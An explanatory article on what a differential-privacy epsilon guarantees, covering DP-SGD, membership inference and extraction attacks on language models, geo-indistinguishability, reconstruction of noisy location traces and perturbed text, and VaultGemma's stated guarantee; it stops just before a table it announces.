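# What a differential-privacy epsilon guarantees against recovering personal records from language models

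## What epsilon limits and what attackers seek

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of how a computation keeps each person's data private. Informally, a computation satisfies it if leaving out any one record would hardly change the probabilities of the possible results. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the idea for databases, where a trusted server computes the true answer to a question, adds random noise from a carefully chosen distribution, and returns the sum. Machine learning researchers now apply the same definition with a trained model in place of the answer. A number called epsilon (ε) measures the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy.

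Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its employees' emails, meaning it trains an existing model further on this smaller set of text. Some of the emails belong to Alice, an employee. The company releases the model and says it was trained with differential privacy at ε = 8. Alice wants to know whether an ε of 8 protects her.

In an experiment close to this case, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 33,000 samples of Enron Corporation email, with phone numbers among the secrets to protect. Their paper, *Empirical Privacy Variance*, lists 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as common choices of epsilon. The experiments in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used 3, 5 and 8. According to Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, deep learning practitioners usually accept an epsilon of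 10 or less, while common database statistics typically get a value below 1. An epsilon of 8 is therefore ordinary for a language model but high for database statistics, the field where differential privacy was first defined.

### Neighbouring datasets and the inequality

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, called neighbours, that differ in exactly one record. D could be all the company's email, and D′ the same email without one of Alice's messages. The company chooses what counts as a record, and a guarantee for one stretch of text protects Alice much less than a guarantee for everything she wrote. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *unbounded differential privacy* as the variant in which neighbours differ by the addition or removal of all of one person's data.

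The company also chooses how the record may change. Under the add-or-remove relation, one dataset has an extra record, while the replace-one relation swaps one record for another and keeps the size the same. Ponomareva and colleagues rate the same epsilon as roughly twice as strong under replace-one. A sum of numbers between −1 and 1 illustrates why. Removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. A reported ε = 8 is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about two unless the report names the relation.

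A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and M(D) is the model it produces from D. S can be any set of models, such as all those that complete "Alice's phone number is" with the right digits. Pr is the probability over the procedure's randomness, with the data held fixed. One record can raise the probability that the model is in S by a factor of at most e^ε, and because either neighbour can serve as D, it can lower that probability by at most the same factor. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so the model cannot depend on the data at all. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8.

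Delta (δ) is a small probability added to the limit set by epsilon. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the worst algorithm the inequality allows. If a given record is present, the algorithm produces an output that reveals it with probability δ, and it never produces that output otherwise. With n records, it would expose about δn of them, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. Hu and colleagues set δ to n^−1.1, which is about 1 in 93,000 for 33,000 samples. δn is then roughly 0.35, which is not very far below one. However, the Gaussian noise in language model training does not fail this catastrophically, because a looser limit still applies when the privacy loss exceeds epsilon.

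### Randomized response

A survey technique from the social sciences illustrates the inequality. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes it for an embarrassing yes/no question. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails, regardless of the truth.

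A person whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4 (1/2 from the first coin plus 1/4 from the second), and a person whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is the same for the answer no. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, with δ = 0.

None of this depends on keeping the coin-flipping procedure secret. Suppose 1,000 people respond and 300 say yes. An analyst who knows the procedure doubles the fraction of yes answers and subtracts one half, to estimate that 10 percent have the property. About 75 of those 100 people say yes, as do about 225 of the other 900, so only about 75 of the 300 yes answers come from people who have the property. When the analyst sees that a particular person said yes, the probability that this person has the property rises from 10 percent to 25 percent, and further analysis of the procedure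 can't make the analyst more certain.

In odds, the belief went from 1:9 to 1:3, a factor of exactly e^ε. The guarantee is much weaker at ε = 8, where the factor is about 2,981 and would turn odds of 1:9 into about 331:1. That is the largest increase the definition permits. How close a real model comes to it depends on how its maker trained it and on what the attacker is after.

### How a training run gets its epsilon

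A company could train a model as usual and add noise to the finished parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why this works badly: in general nobody has a tight account of how much the final parameters depend on one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), adds noise during training instead. Ordinary training repeatedly computes gradients, which give the direction in which to move the parameters so as to reduce the model's error, and takes a small step each time. One step of DP-SGD goes like this:

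1. Sample a batch. Each record enters with probability q, the intended batch size divided by the number of records. With q = 0.01, Alice's email sits out 99 steps in 100 on average.
2. Compute the gradient for each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients. Alice's email can now move the sum by no more than C.
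5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. With σ = 4, the typical noise in a single coordinate is four times the most that Alice's email could contribute.
6. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters by a small step against the noisy gradient.

To limit each example's influence, private training must clip the examples' gradients before averaging them. Developers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, but for those purposes clipping the average is usually enough, and one odd email can still dominate that average. The model can learn despite the noise added for privacy because many examples shift the sum of the gradients in the same direction, while the noise stays the same size regardless of batch size.

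The privacy accountant is the calculation that turns all these steps into one epsilon. Its inputs are the noise level σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. The clipping length C does not affect the result, because the noise scales with it. Epsilon grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, so more noise lowers it and a higher sampling rate or a longer run raises it. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, or about a hundred passes through the data, the accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem before it gives 9.34. Both figures describe the same noise and the same model, and the lower one comes from a better proof. A correctly computed epsilon is therefore a proven upper limit, and the true privacy loss may be lower. Developers commonly fix a target epsilon and solve for the noise, as Hu and colleagues did.

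Under the post-processing property, no computation on the model weakens the guarantee unless it also uses the emails. Alice's ε = 8 therefore covers every prompt a stranger types into the model and every analysis of its parameters.

Privacy losses add up across several releases about the same records, a rule called composition. If the company trains a second model on the same email, also at ε = 8, the simplest version of the rule gives ε = 16 for the pair, though a finer calculation can sometimes prove a smaller ε.

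### Four attacker goals

Attacks on a trained model differ in what the attacker already has and what they want to learn. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes them as games in which a challenger trains a model and an attacker with access to it makes a guess. Four attacker goals matter for Alice.

Membership inference is deciding whether a known record was in the training data. Suppose an attacker already has one of Alice's emails and wants to know whether the company trained on it. The answer can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker has the text. If the training data were the correspondence of a harassment inquiry, the presence of her email would link her to the inquiry, much as a person's presence in a dataset of infected patients reveals an infection.

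Attribute inference is guessing an unknown property of a person whose other details are known. For example, an attacker who knows all of Alice's message to the payroll office except the salary in it can try different salaries and see which version gets the highest probability from the model.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker produces an unknown training record, or a close copy, from the released model. For example, Alice once wrote to her doctor from her work account, and an attacker who has never seen the message tries to recover it from the model's parameters. This may worry her far more than membership inference does, since everyone already knows that she works there and that the company trained on staff email. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, make the same point about social networks, where participation is usually public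 but people want to keep their messages private.

Extraction means getting a language model to output text from its training data. For example, an attacker types the opening lines of Alice's email signature, and the model continues with her phone number. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small models on Enron email, prompted them with the text that preceded a phone number, and counted a success only if every digit matched. This kind of attack requires only the ability to prompt the model, not access to its parameters.

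Membership, meaning whether a record was in the training data, is a single bit of information. An attacker who can reconstruct Alice's email also learns that it was in the data, so a defence against membership inference protects against reconstruction too, as Hayes and colleagues note. But a model can leak the fact that her email was in the data without leaking its text. Hayes and colleagues put the epsilon needed for meaningful protection of membership at around 1. Much larger values may be enough to prevent reconstruction, though their evidence for this comes from image classifiers. A developer who reports ε = 8 is in effect relying on a larger epsilon being enough to prevent reconstruction.

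### The informed attacker and the baseline

The guarantee holds even against an informed attacker, who knows the training algorithm and every training record except the target. In Alice's case, that means all of the company's training email except one message. Abadi and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and controls some or all of the other records, as can happen when the data come from the public. Hayes and colleagues also let the attacker see the noisy gradients from every training step, because the proof for DP-SGD covers those too.

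Although it is hard to imagine anyone in this position, the assumption is useful because a limit on the informed attacker also limits every weaker one, including people who later obtain data that nobody foresaw. Dwork and Roth recall how researchers identified Netflix subscribers in supposedly anonymous viewing histories by matching them with public film ratings. Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm and holds whatever other data exist, so a matching database helps an attacker no more against people in the training set than against people outside it.

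An attacker may also guess right without access to the released output, and the baseline is the probability of doing so. A blind guess at a ten-digit phone number has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right. But the Enron examples that Hu and colleagues print include office numbers with the same first six digits. An attacker who knows those six has only four left to guess, which raises the baseline to 1 in 10,000.

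Raw success rates mislead for this reason. Salem and colleagues give the extreme case of an attribute with only one possible value, where every attacker scores 100 percent and learns nothing. Researchers correct for the baseline in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Suppose 60 percent of Alice's colleagues have children, and an attack correctly guesses whether a colleague has children 70 percent of the time. The method in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the baseline, giving an advantage of 10 percentage points. Salem and colleagues also divide that advantage by the 40 points between the baseline and 100 percent, which gives 0.25.

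### The change that one record makes

Epsilon limits how much difference Alice's record makes, but not the chance that somebody guesses something true about her. Mireshghallah's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, define a leak of Alice's record as anything one could infer about her from a model trained with it but not from a model trained without it. If a clinical trial finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that Alice smokes may raise her premiums. The trial would have reached the same finding without her, so by this definition nothing leaked, although she is worse off. It would be a leak if the results disclosed that Alice herself has cancer. The company's model can likewise learn from thousands of other people's messages what engineers there earn, and anyone who knows Alice's job can then estimate her pay whether or not her own emails were in the data.

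Dwork and Roth state the guarantee in terms of harm. Setting δ aside, using Alice's record multiplies the probability of any event she fears by at most e^ε. Suppose the event had a one in a million chance without her record. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1 in a million, and Alice has little reason to care whether she takes part. At ε = 8 the multiplier is about 2,981, so the limit is about 0.3 percent. If the chance without her record were one in a thousand, the same multiplier would put the limit above one, and the guarantee in this form would rule out almost nothing.

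Such products overstate the danger for many algorithms, because an epsilon and a delta only coarsely summarize what the noise does. Kulynych and colleagues calculated the risk for the state-level 2020 US Census data, which the Census Bureau released at ε = 10.6. Under a standard analysis, an attribute inference attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over its baseline. Their own analysis, which uses the full trade-off curve between an attacker's false alarms and misses, lowers this to 52 points at the worst possible baseline. For an attacker trying to learn whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the gain is below 0.001 points.

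## What a known noise distribution reveals about perturbed locations and text

The noise distribution is public by design, like the coin-flip rules in randomized response, and only the value drawn each time is secret. This applies both to the Gaussian noise in a training run and to the noise a phone adds to its location before sending it to an app. Analysts need to know the distribution to correct their estimates and to judge how far off the estimates may be.

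Hiding the formula would not protect people much anyway. Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms*, trained a neural network to move noisy GPS traces back towards the true routes. In four of their tests, the dataset, kind of noise and epsilon all differed from those used in training. The network failed in one of these tests, but in the other three it cut the average distance to the true route by 23, 49 and 66 percent.

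"Inverting" noise with a known distribution can mean four different things. Suppose Alice's phone adds noise to her location whenever she searches for restaurants in an app.

The app's owner can use Bayesian inference to rank the places where Alice might be, combining one noisy position with general knowledge, such as the fact that she is probably not in the middle of the river. The guarantee already accounts for this inference, because epsilon limits how far a single noisy position can shift the ranking.

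The owner can also collect noisy positions from thousands of users and work out how many of them were in each district. Such population totals are usually why the data is collected. The analyst of the coin-flip survey was also recovering a population total from noisy data.

If Alice's phone reports her position from the same flat every evening, adding new random noise each time, the errors cancel and the average of the reports approaches her address. The guarantee also accounts for this, but only through composition, in which each report adds to the total epsilon. After enough evenings, the total is too large for the guarantee to rule anything out.

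Finally, some faulty programs round numbers in a way that lets an attacker work out the exact noise and subtract it. This does break the guarantee, because the output no longer follows the distribution in the proof.

### Geo-indistinguishability

Ordinary differential privacy suits a single position badly. If Alice's location is the whole dataset, any two places on Earth are neighbours, and a report that looks much the same from Paris as from London won't help her find dinner in either. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a version of the guarantee that weakens with distance. Let K be the procedure that turns a true position into a random reported one. It satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for any two positions x and x′ and any region Z,

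Pr[K(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[K(x′) ∈ Z],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two positions. This is the usual inequality with epsilon multiplied by the distance and with no delta.

Epsilon is now measured per unit of distance, so 2 per kilometre is the same as 0.002 per metre, and neither is comparable with an ε of 2 for a language model. At 2 per kilometre, any given report is at most e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as likely from one street corner as from another 100 metres away. For two districts 5 km apart, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. The report may therefore reveal which part of the city Alice is in, which the app needs, but not which corner she is standing on.

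Andrés and colleagues achieve this with planar Laplace noise, whose density at a reported point z is

(ε²/2π) · e^(−ε·d(x, z)).

To generate a report, the phone picks a direction uniformly at random and draws a distance from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1/ε. The average distance is 2/ε, or 1 km at ε = 2 per kilometre.

This noise satisfies the definition because of the triangle inequality. For a given report z, the density from x is e^(ε·(d(x′, z) − d(x, z))) times the density from x′. The distances from x and x′ to z can't differ by more than d(x, x′), so this factor is at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)). The proof holds even if the formula is public.

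### Inference from one report

Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, translated the definition into an attacker's chance of being wrong. Suppose the attacker knows that Alice is in one of two equally likely places, half a kilometre apart, and that her phone uses ε = 2 per kilometre. One report can change the odds by a factor of at most e^(2 × 0.5) = e, or about 2.7. Odds of 1:1 can therefore become 2.7:1, which raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 50 percent to at most 73 percent. Oya and colleagues doubt that this counts as high indistinguishability.

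The 73 percent is a worst case. The factor comes close to e only if the report is roughly in line with the two places and beyond one of them. If the report is equally far from both, the attacker learns nothing from it about which is the true location.

Now suppose the attacker starts with odds of 9:1 that Alice is at home and not at the clinic half a kilometre away. A report that favours home as strongly as possible raises the odds to about 24.5:1, or 96 percent. A report that favours the clinic as strongly as possible lowers them to 3.3:1, which still leaves home at 77 percent. The attacker will therefore guess home whatever the report and will be right 90 percent of the time on average, the same as without a report. The 96 percent is higher than the 73 percent reached from even odds because the attacker was already 90 percent sure, but the limit on the factor is the same in both cases.

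This is why Oya and colleagues note that geo-indistinguishability does not guarantee a minimum error when the two places are not equally likely. Andrés and colleagues make the same point with an attacker who knows that someone is at an airport but not which one. Any location report accurate enough to find a nearby restaurant reveals the city, and therefore the airport. The attacker learns a great deal from the report because the possible airports are far apart and the guarantee between them is weak.

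Researchers have not agreed on how much protection is enough. Andrés and colleagues' strongest setting was a factor of 2 within 200 metres. Oya and colleagues found later papers that used factors from 1.4 to 10 within a chosen radius. An attacker choosing between two equally likely places separated by the stated distance could be right up to 58 percent of the time with a factor of 1.4, 67 percent with a factor of 2 and 91 percent with a factor of 10.

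Stronger protection makes location reports less accurate. To hold this attacker to 60 percent for places within 200 metres of each other, planar Laplace noise has to move the report by 1 km on average, and 5 percent of reports land more than 2.3 km away. That may be accurate enough for a weather forecast, but not for finding a bar within walking distance. A refinement that shifts each noisy report towards popular places, without using the true position again, reduced the average to 578 metres in tests on check-ins from the social network Gowalla. It reduced the largest errors less, and 5 percent of reports still landed more than 2.1 km away.

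Oya and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to how much the answer depends on one person. Adding Alice to a database changes a count by 1, so a little noise hides her among thousands of others, but a location query is entirely about Alice. A database can offer an exponent of 0.01 for a count without losing much accuracy. To get the same exponent between places 100 metres apart, the phone would have to shift her reported location by an average of 20 km.

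### Averaging repeated reports

One report at ε = 2 per kilometre has a root-mean-square error of √6/ε, or about 1.2 km. If Alice's phone sends 100 independent reports from her home, the error of their mean is ten times smaller, about 120 metres, which is close enough to pick out her block.

An attacker who averages the reports hardly needs the formula for the noise, only the assumption that the errors have no preferred direction. An attacker who knows that the noise is planar Laplace can do slightly better by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, which reduces the error to about 100 metres. Keeping the distribution secret would therefore have added about 20 metres to the attacker's error in locating Alice.

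Andrés and colleagues prove that n independent reports at ε satisfy the definition at nε, so 100 reports at 2 per kilometre total 200 per kilometre. For two places half a kilometre apart, the limit on the change in odds rises from a factor of e to a factor of e^100, which has 44 digits. The guarantee still holds, but it no longer rules out anything an attacker could want to do. Alice's phone would protect her better by drawing the noise for her home once and sending the same false position every evening. An attacker would then learn nothing more about where she lives from the repeats, but would still learn that she had come back.

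An attacker can also combine reports from a user who is moving. *Personalized 3D Spatiotemporal Trajectory Privacy Protection with Differential and Distortion Geo-Perturbation* (2025) describes an attacker who knows the noise distribution, the places a user is likely to be, and the probability of moving from any place to any other, estimated from past behaviour. After each report, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is at each place, then uses the movement probabilities to predict the next position. That prediction is the starting point for interpreting the next report.

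In the example with two equally likely places, suppose people stay where they are between reports with probability 0.9. The first report raises the attacker's confidence in Alice's location from 50 to 73 percent. Because she may have moved, this falls to 68 percent before the second report, which can then raise it to 86 percent. If she were certain to stay put, two reports could raise it to 88 percent, so ordinary movement reduces the attacker's confidence very little.

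### Measured attacks on location traces

Primault, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014), in *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice*, tested planar Laplace noise on a month of GPS data from 536 San Francisco taxis and on traces from 61 of the volunteers who recorded the Geolife dataset in Beijing. They first looked for places where a person had stayed for at least an hour on more than one occasion, such as a home or an office. They then added noise to each point separately, with epsilon set to 1.4, 3.6 or 6.9 per kilometre, and repeated the search on the noisy traces with a wider radius.

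The search matched about 61 to 73 percent of the real places. This overstates the attack's success, because Primault and colleagues counted a real place as found if it was the nearest one to an inferred place, however far away, and they widened the search radius to reach 70 percent where possible. The distances are more informative. Under the weakest protection, 80 percent of the inferred places lay within 200 metres of a real one, compared with only 20 to 25 percent under the strongest, which moves each point by 1.4 km on average.

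They also tried to match each anonymous noisy trace to a person whose regular places they already knew. For the Beijing volunteers, this worked in 63 percent of cases with the strongest protection and 90 percent with the weakest, while a random guess among 61 people would be right less than 2 percent of the time. For the taxis, it worked in only 6 to 10 percent of cases. Taxi drivers all stop at the airport and the company car park, while most people have a home and a workplace that few others share. The attack on the taxis was still roughly 30 to 50 times better than a random guess among 536 taxis, which is right about 0.2 percent of the time.

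The neural network of Buchholz and colleagues exploits a different weakness. Random noise produces impossible routes, in which cars leave the road and ships cross land or zigzag on the open sea. They trained the network on pairs of true and noisy traces to turn such routes into plausible ones. They tested it on simple Laplace noise and on a more refined mechanism that builds a false route by drawing the length and direction of each step at random. For Beijing taxis, the network cut the average distance to the true route by more than 80 percent under Laplace noise with ε up to 1, and by more than 68 percent under the refined mechanism. When they trained it on other people's traces from the Geolife set, the reduction under the refined mechanism was still about 61 percent.

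As a baseline for these percentages, an attacker who ignored the release and guessed the middle of Beijing would also remove most of the error from Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. That noise has a scale of about 165 km, because it had to hide any movement a taxi could make between two readings, up to 16.5 km. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from knowing how taxis in Beijing move, and less from the particular driver's noisy trace. Consistent with this, the refined mechanism's epsilon made almost no difference to the results, and a network trained at ε = 0.1 did just as well at ε = 1.

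Buchholz and colleagues attribute their attack's success to mechanisms that ignore what real routes look like, not to a flaw in differential privacy itself. The post-processing property supports them. The network computes its output from the noisy trace and other people's data, so the output is subject to the same epsilon as the trace. *Learning to Attack* (2025) reviews earlier attacks that also recovered sensitive routes despite differential privacy, including iTracker, which works on several people's noisy traces at once.

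In the largest recent test, *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) studied 75 days of movements by 100,000 people in an unnamed Japanese city. The data's publishers had replaced coordinates and dates with relative values but had added no noise. Mishra and colleagues compared the density of the traces with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities and found that it fitted Nagoya. They then matched the quiet days to public holidays, which gave a starting date of 15 September 2019. In the recovered data, 68 percent of people had a unique combination of home and workplace.

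They then tested whether formal noise would have helped by adding planar Laplace noise with a privacy radius of 1 km to every point. Nagoya was still the best match, and the error in locating people's homes grew only to a limited extent. The match to Nagoya does not violate the guarantee, because the shape of a city is a fact about the whole population, and noise that hides which street someone is on will not hide it. The home-location result concerns individuals, and Mishra and colleagues attribute it to repeated visits to the same places.

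The other test used a version of randomized response on a map divided into k cells. The phone reports its true cell with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise reports a random other cell. An analyst who knows these probabilities can correct the totals for each cell. At ε of 2 or less per report, people's homes and workplaces became much harder to find, but the corrected population map was badly distorted. At 6 or more, the map was accurate, but the attack on homes and workplaces worked nearly as well as it had without noise.

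At ε = 6, an attacker can find Alice's home from repeated reports, even though almost every report is false. If the map is the dataset's full grid of 40,000 cells, the phone reports the true cell only about 1 percent of the time. But the false reports scatter over the whole grid, while the true ones all fall in one cell. In 500 night-time reports, her home cell would come up about five times, and any other given cell would have roughly a 1 percent chance of coming up at all, so the attacker can pick the most frequent cell. At ε = 2, the phone would report the true cell about once in 5,400 reports, so her home would probably not appear even once in 500. The total epsilon for 500 reports at 6 each is 3,000, which is too high to guarantee meaningful protection.

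### Text perturbed word by word

Language researchers have applied the same design to text. They replace the map with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. A method called MadLib adds noise to each word's position and outputs the word nearest to the result. Alice could run it on her own computer before pasting an email into a chatbot, so she would not have to trust the chatbot's owner with the original.

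As with locations, the guarantee weakens with distance, so two similar words are harder to tell apart than two unrelated ones. It also covers only one word at a time, and the epsilons of all the words in a text add up. At ε = 1 per word, the average Enron email, with 77 words, has a total epsilon of 77, and the average Yelp review has a total of about 208, according to *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025).

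Perturbed text resembles the repeated reports from Alice's home in another way. MadLib perturbs each word independently, but the words in a sentence depend on one another, so each word that survives is a clue to those that did not. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, give an example about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. At ε = 8 per word, MadLib changed "Copenhagen" to "lewisham" and "Denmark" to "netherlands", and garbled the name of the previous year's winner, but left "eurovision", "song" and "2014" unchanged. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, restored the city, the country and the winner's name.

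Pang and colleagues ran this attack on 284 Wikipedia passages of 64 words each. They gave language models each perturbed passage with an example of the task and asked for the original. When they could change a model's parameters, they instead fine-tuned it on pairs of perturbed and original texts, then tested it on sources including Enron email. The table shows the share of passages in which the attack recovered at least one altered identifier, such as a name, date or place, and, in brackets, the share of all altered identifiers recovered.

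| Model and text (Pang and colleagues) | ε = 12 per word | ε = 8 per word | ε = 4 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 94% (56%) | 77% (27%) | 9% (1.0%) |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 91% (47%) | 65% (17%) | 6% (0.7%) |
| Llama 2 70B, Wikipedia | 72% (23%) | 44% (8%) | 4% (0.3%) |
| OPT-6.7B after fine-tuning, Enron email | 58% (17%) | 39% (7%) | 5% (0.6%) |

The paper's headline rates, shown outside the brackets, overstate how much an attacker recovers. A passage with ten altered names counts as a success if the model restores one of them. Pang and colleagues also assume that the Wikipedia passages were in the models' training data, so a model can restore Copenhagen from what it learned about Eurovision in training. It can't recall a private email this way unless it was trained on that email.

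Recovering identifiers does not require memory of the exact text, however. At ε = 12, a fine-tuned OPT-6.7B recovered at least one identifier in 64 percent of passages it had not seen in training, the same rate as for Wikipedia text it had seen. At ε = 8, the rates were 45 percent for unseen passages and 52 percent for seen ones.

The Enron example from Pang and colleagues shows what such a success can look like. The email reports a telephone call with several Californian chief executives. MadLib at ε = 8 left some first names in the header intact, and two of the five fine-tuned models completed several of them with the right surnames, which occur in thousands of other Enron emails. None of the five recovered the news of the call. An attacker who simply guessed the company's most frequent correspondents would also have had some successes, so part of the 39 percent in the table is baseline.

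*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the best possible attack on word replacement and the success rate it can reach, which gives designers a benchmark that doesn't depend on the skill of current attackers. A practical attack based on this work improved on the success rate of the best earlier one by 46.4 percent, at ε = 4 on a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. An earlier attack's failure at a given epsilon is therefore weak evidence that the text is safe.

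Meisenbacher and colleagues found that reconstruction can also help the writer. They perturbed Yelp reviews, posts from a mental health forum and Enron emails with four methods, including MadLib, and gave every document in a collection the same total epsilon. Four language models then tried to restore the originals after seeing three worked examples. The restored text was closer in meaning to the original than the perturbed text was in nearly every case, and in every case at least one model produced text that read more smoothly than the perturbed version.

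To measure privacy, they trained a classifier to identify the author of each text. They trained one version on ordinary text and another, representing an attacker who knows the method and its epsilon, on text perturbed in the same way. On Yelp reviews by ten authors, the second version identified the right author 95 percent of the time from the original text and 73 percent of the time after MadLib perturbed it with a base epsilon of 1 per word. When GPT-4o mini then rewrote the perturbed reviews, it replaced much of what was left of each author's style with its own, and the rate dropped to 26 percent, not far above the 17 percent from always naming the most prolific author.

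In the Enron results, the effect of rewriting depended heavily on the attacker. With a base epsilon of 10, rewriting by GPT-4o mini lowered the informed attacker's rate slightly, from 28 to 26 percent. It nearly doubled the rate of the attacker who had trained on ordinary text, from 12 to 23 percent, because the rewritten emails looked more like normal ones. With 1-Diffractor, another of the methods, rewriting usually made Yelp reviewers easier to identify.

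Whether Alice gains from this depends on who does the rewriting. If she rewrites the perturbed email herself and sends only the result, the recipient never sees the perturbed version or any clues the rewriting removed. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend this use. If she sends the perturbed email, an attacker can rewrite it, try both versions, and keep whichever works better. The formal guarantee is the same either way, because post-processing can't weaken it, but at a total epsilon of 77 or 208 it provides almost no protection. The experiments did measure real protection, but only against particular attackers, so it would have to be measured again for new ones.

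### Noise on each record and noise on a sum

In all of these attacks, the attacker has a noisy copy of one person's position or text. DP-SGD releases no such copy, because it adds noise to a sum in which Alice's email contributes only one term.

Adding noise once to the sum of the gradients lets a model learn much faster than adding the same amount to each gradient. Suppose a company trains on 33,000 emails with a sampling rate of 0.01, which gives batches of about 330, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 times the clipping length C to each batch's sum. If all the emails in a batch pull the model in the same direction, their gradients add up to as much as 330C, against noise of 4C. If each employee's computer instead added that much noise to each gradient before sending it in, the noise in the sum would be 4C × √330, or about 73C. Adding noise only to the sum requires a trusted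 party who sees the raw emails, in this case the company, but it lets the model learn despite noise that would hide any single email.

Averaging is still a concern because training uses Alice's email many times, in about 100 batches over 10,000 steps. An informed attacker who sees every noisy sum can subtract everyone else's expected contribution and add up what is left. Her email has contributed at most 100C in one direction. The noise over 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 4C × √10,000, or 400C, so her contribution is at most a quarter of the typical noise. That ratio is q√T/σ, which largely determines epsilon. The privacy accountant has counted every use of her email before the company releases the model, whereas a phone that sends a new noisy position each evening keeps adding to a privacy loss that nobody may be tracking. But the accountant counts the uses of one record, and a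 phone number that Alice puts at the end of fifty emails contributes through all fifty.

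## Find out what counts as one record

If the company's ε = 8 applies to one email, the simplest limit for the fifty emails that end with Alice's phone number is 50 × 8 = 400. Since e^400 has 174 digits, the guarantee then rules out nothing. If the ε = 8 applies to everything Alice sent, the fifty emails together count as one record and the limit stays at 8. To judge the number, Alice needs to know what counts as one record, as well as the neighbour relation, the delta, and which training stages and outputs the guarantee covers.

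### VaultGemma's guarantee

Google published these details for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it released in September 2025 and trained with DP-SGD from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a sequence holds roughly 750 words of English.

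Google cut long documents into several of these sequences and packed short documents together into one. If Alice once posted her phone number in a short forum message, the message may share a sequence with a stranger's recipe, and the two then count as one record. An essay of 5,120 tokens takes up at least five records.

The neighbour relation is zeroing-out, which replaces one sequence with a blank that adds nothing to the gradients. Like add-or-remove, it compares a model that learned from Alice's message with one that did not. If her message is instead swapped for a different one, the simplest limit doubles to ε = 4.

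The dataset's 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences. Delta times the number of sequences, δn, is then about 1.4, when it should be far below one. The delta therefore gives weaker protection than its small size suggests, although Gaussian noise avoids the worst kind of failure.

The guarantee covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large general collection of text. Anyone who fine-tunes VaultGemma on other text needs a separate guarantee for that text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* examines this situation by adding sensitive data during fine-tuning, with and without noise.

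The guarantee covers the model's parameters, which anyone can download, and everything people generate with them. It does not cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which Google reused from earlier models and had built without differential privacy. It also does not cover statistics that Google calculates by comparing the model with its training data, as in its memorization test, because those calculations use the data again.

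### Copies and long documents

A sequence that occurs twice counts as two records. Google sampled documents from most of its sources fewer than three times, but it sampled some documents as many as seven times. The ε of 2 therefore does not limit the combined effect of a forum message sampled seven times.

Group privacy gives a weaker limit for several records at once. To derive it, imagine removing the seven copies one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^2, so removing all seven changes it by at most e^14. Delta grows as well, because the factors from the other steps multiply the δ of each step. For k records, the total is

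δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The table applies this rule to VaultGemma.

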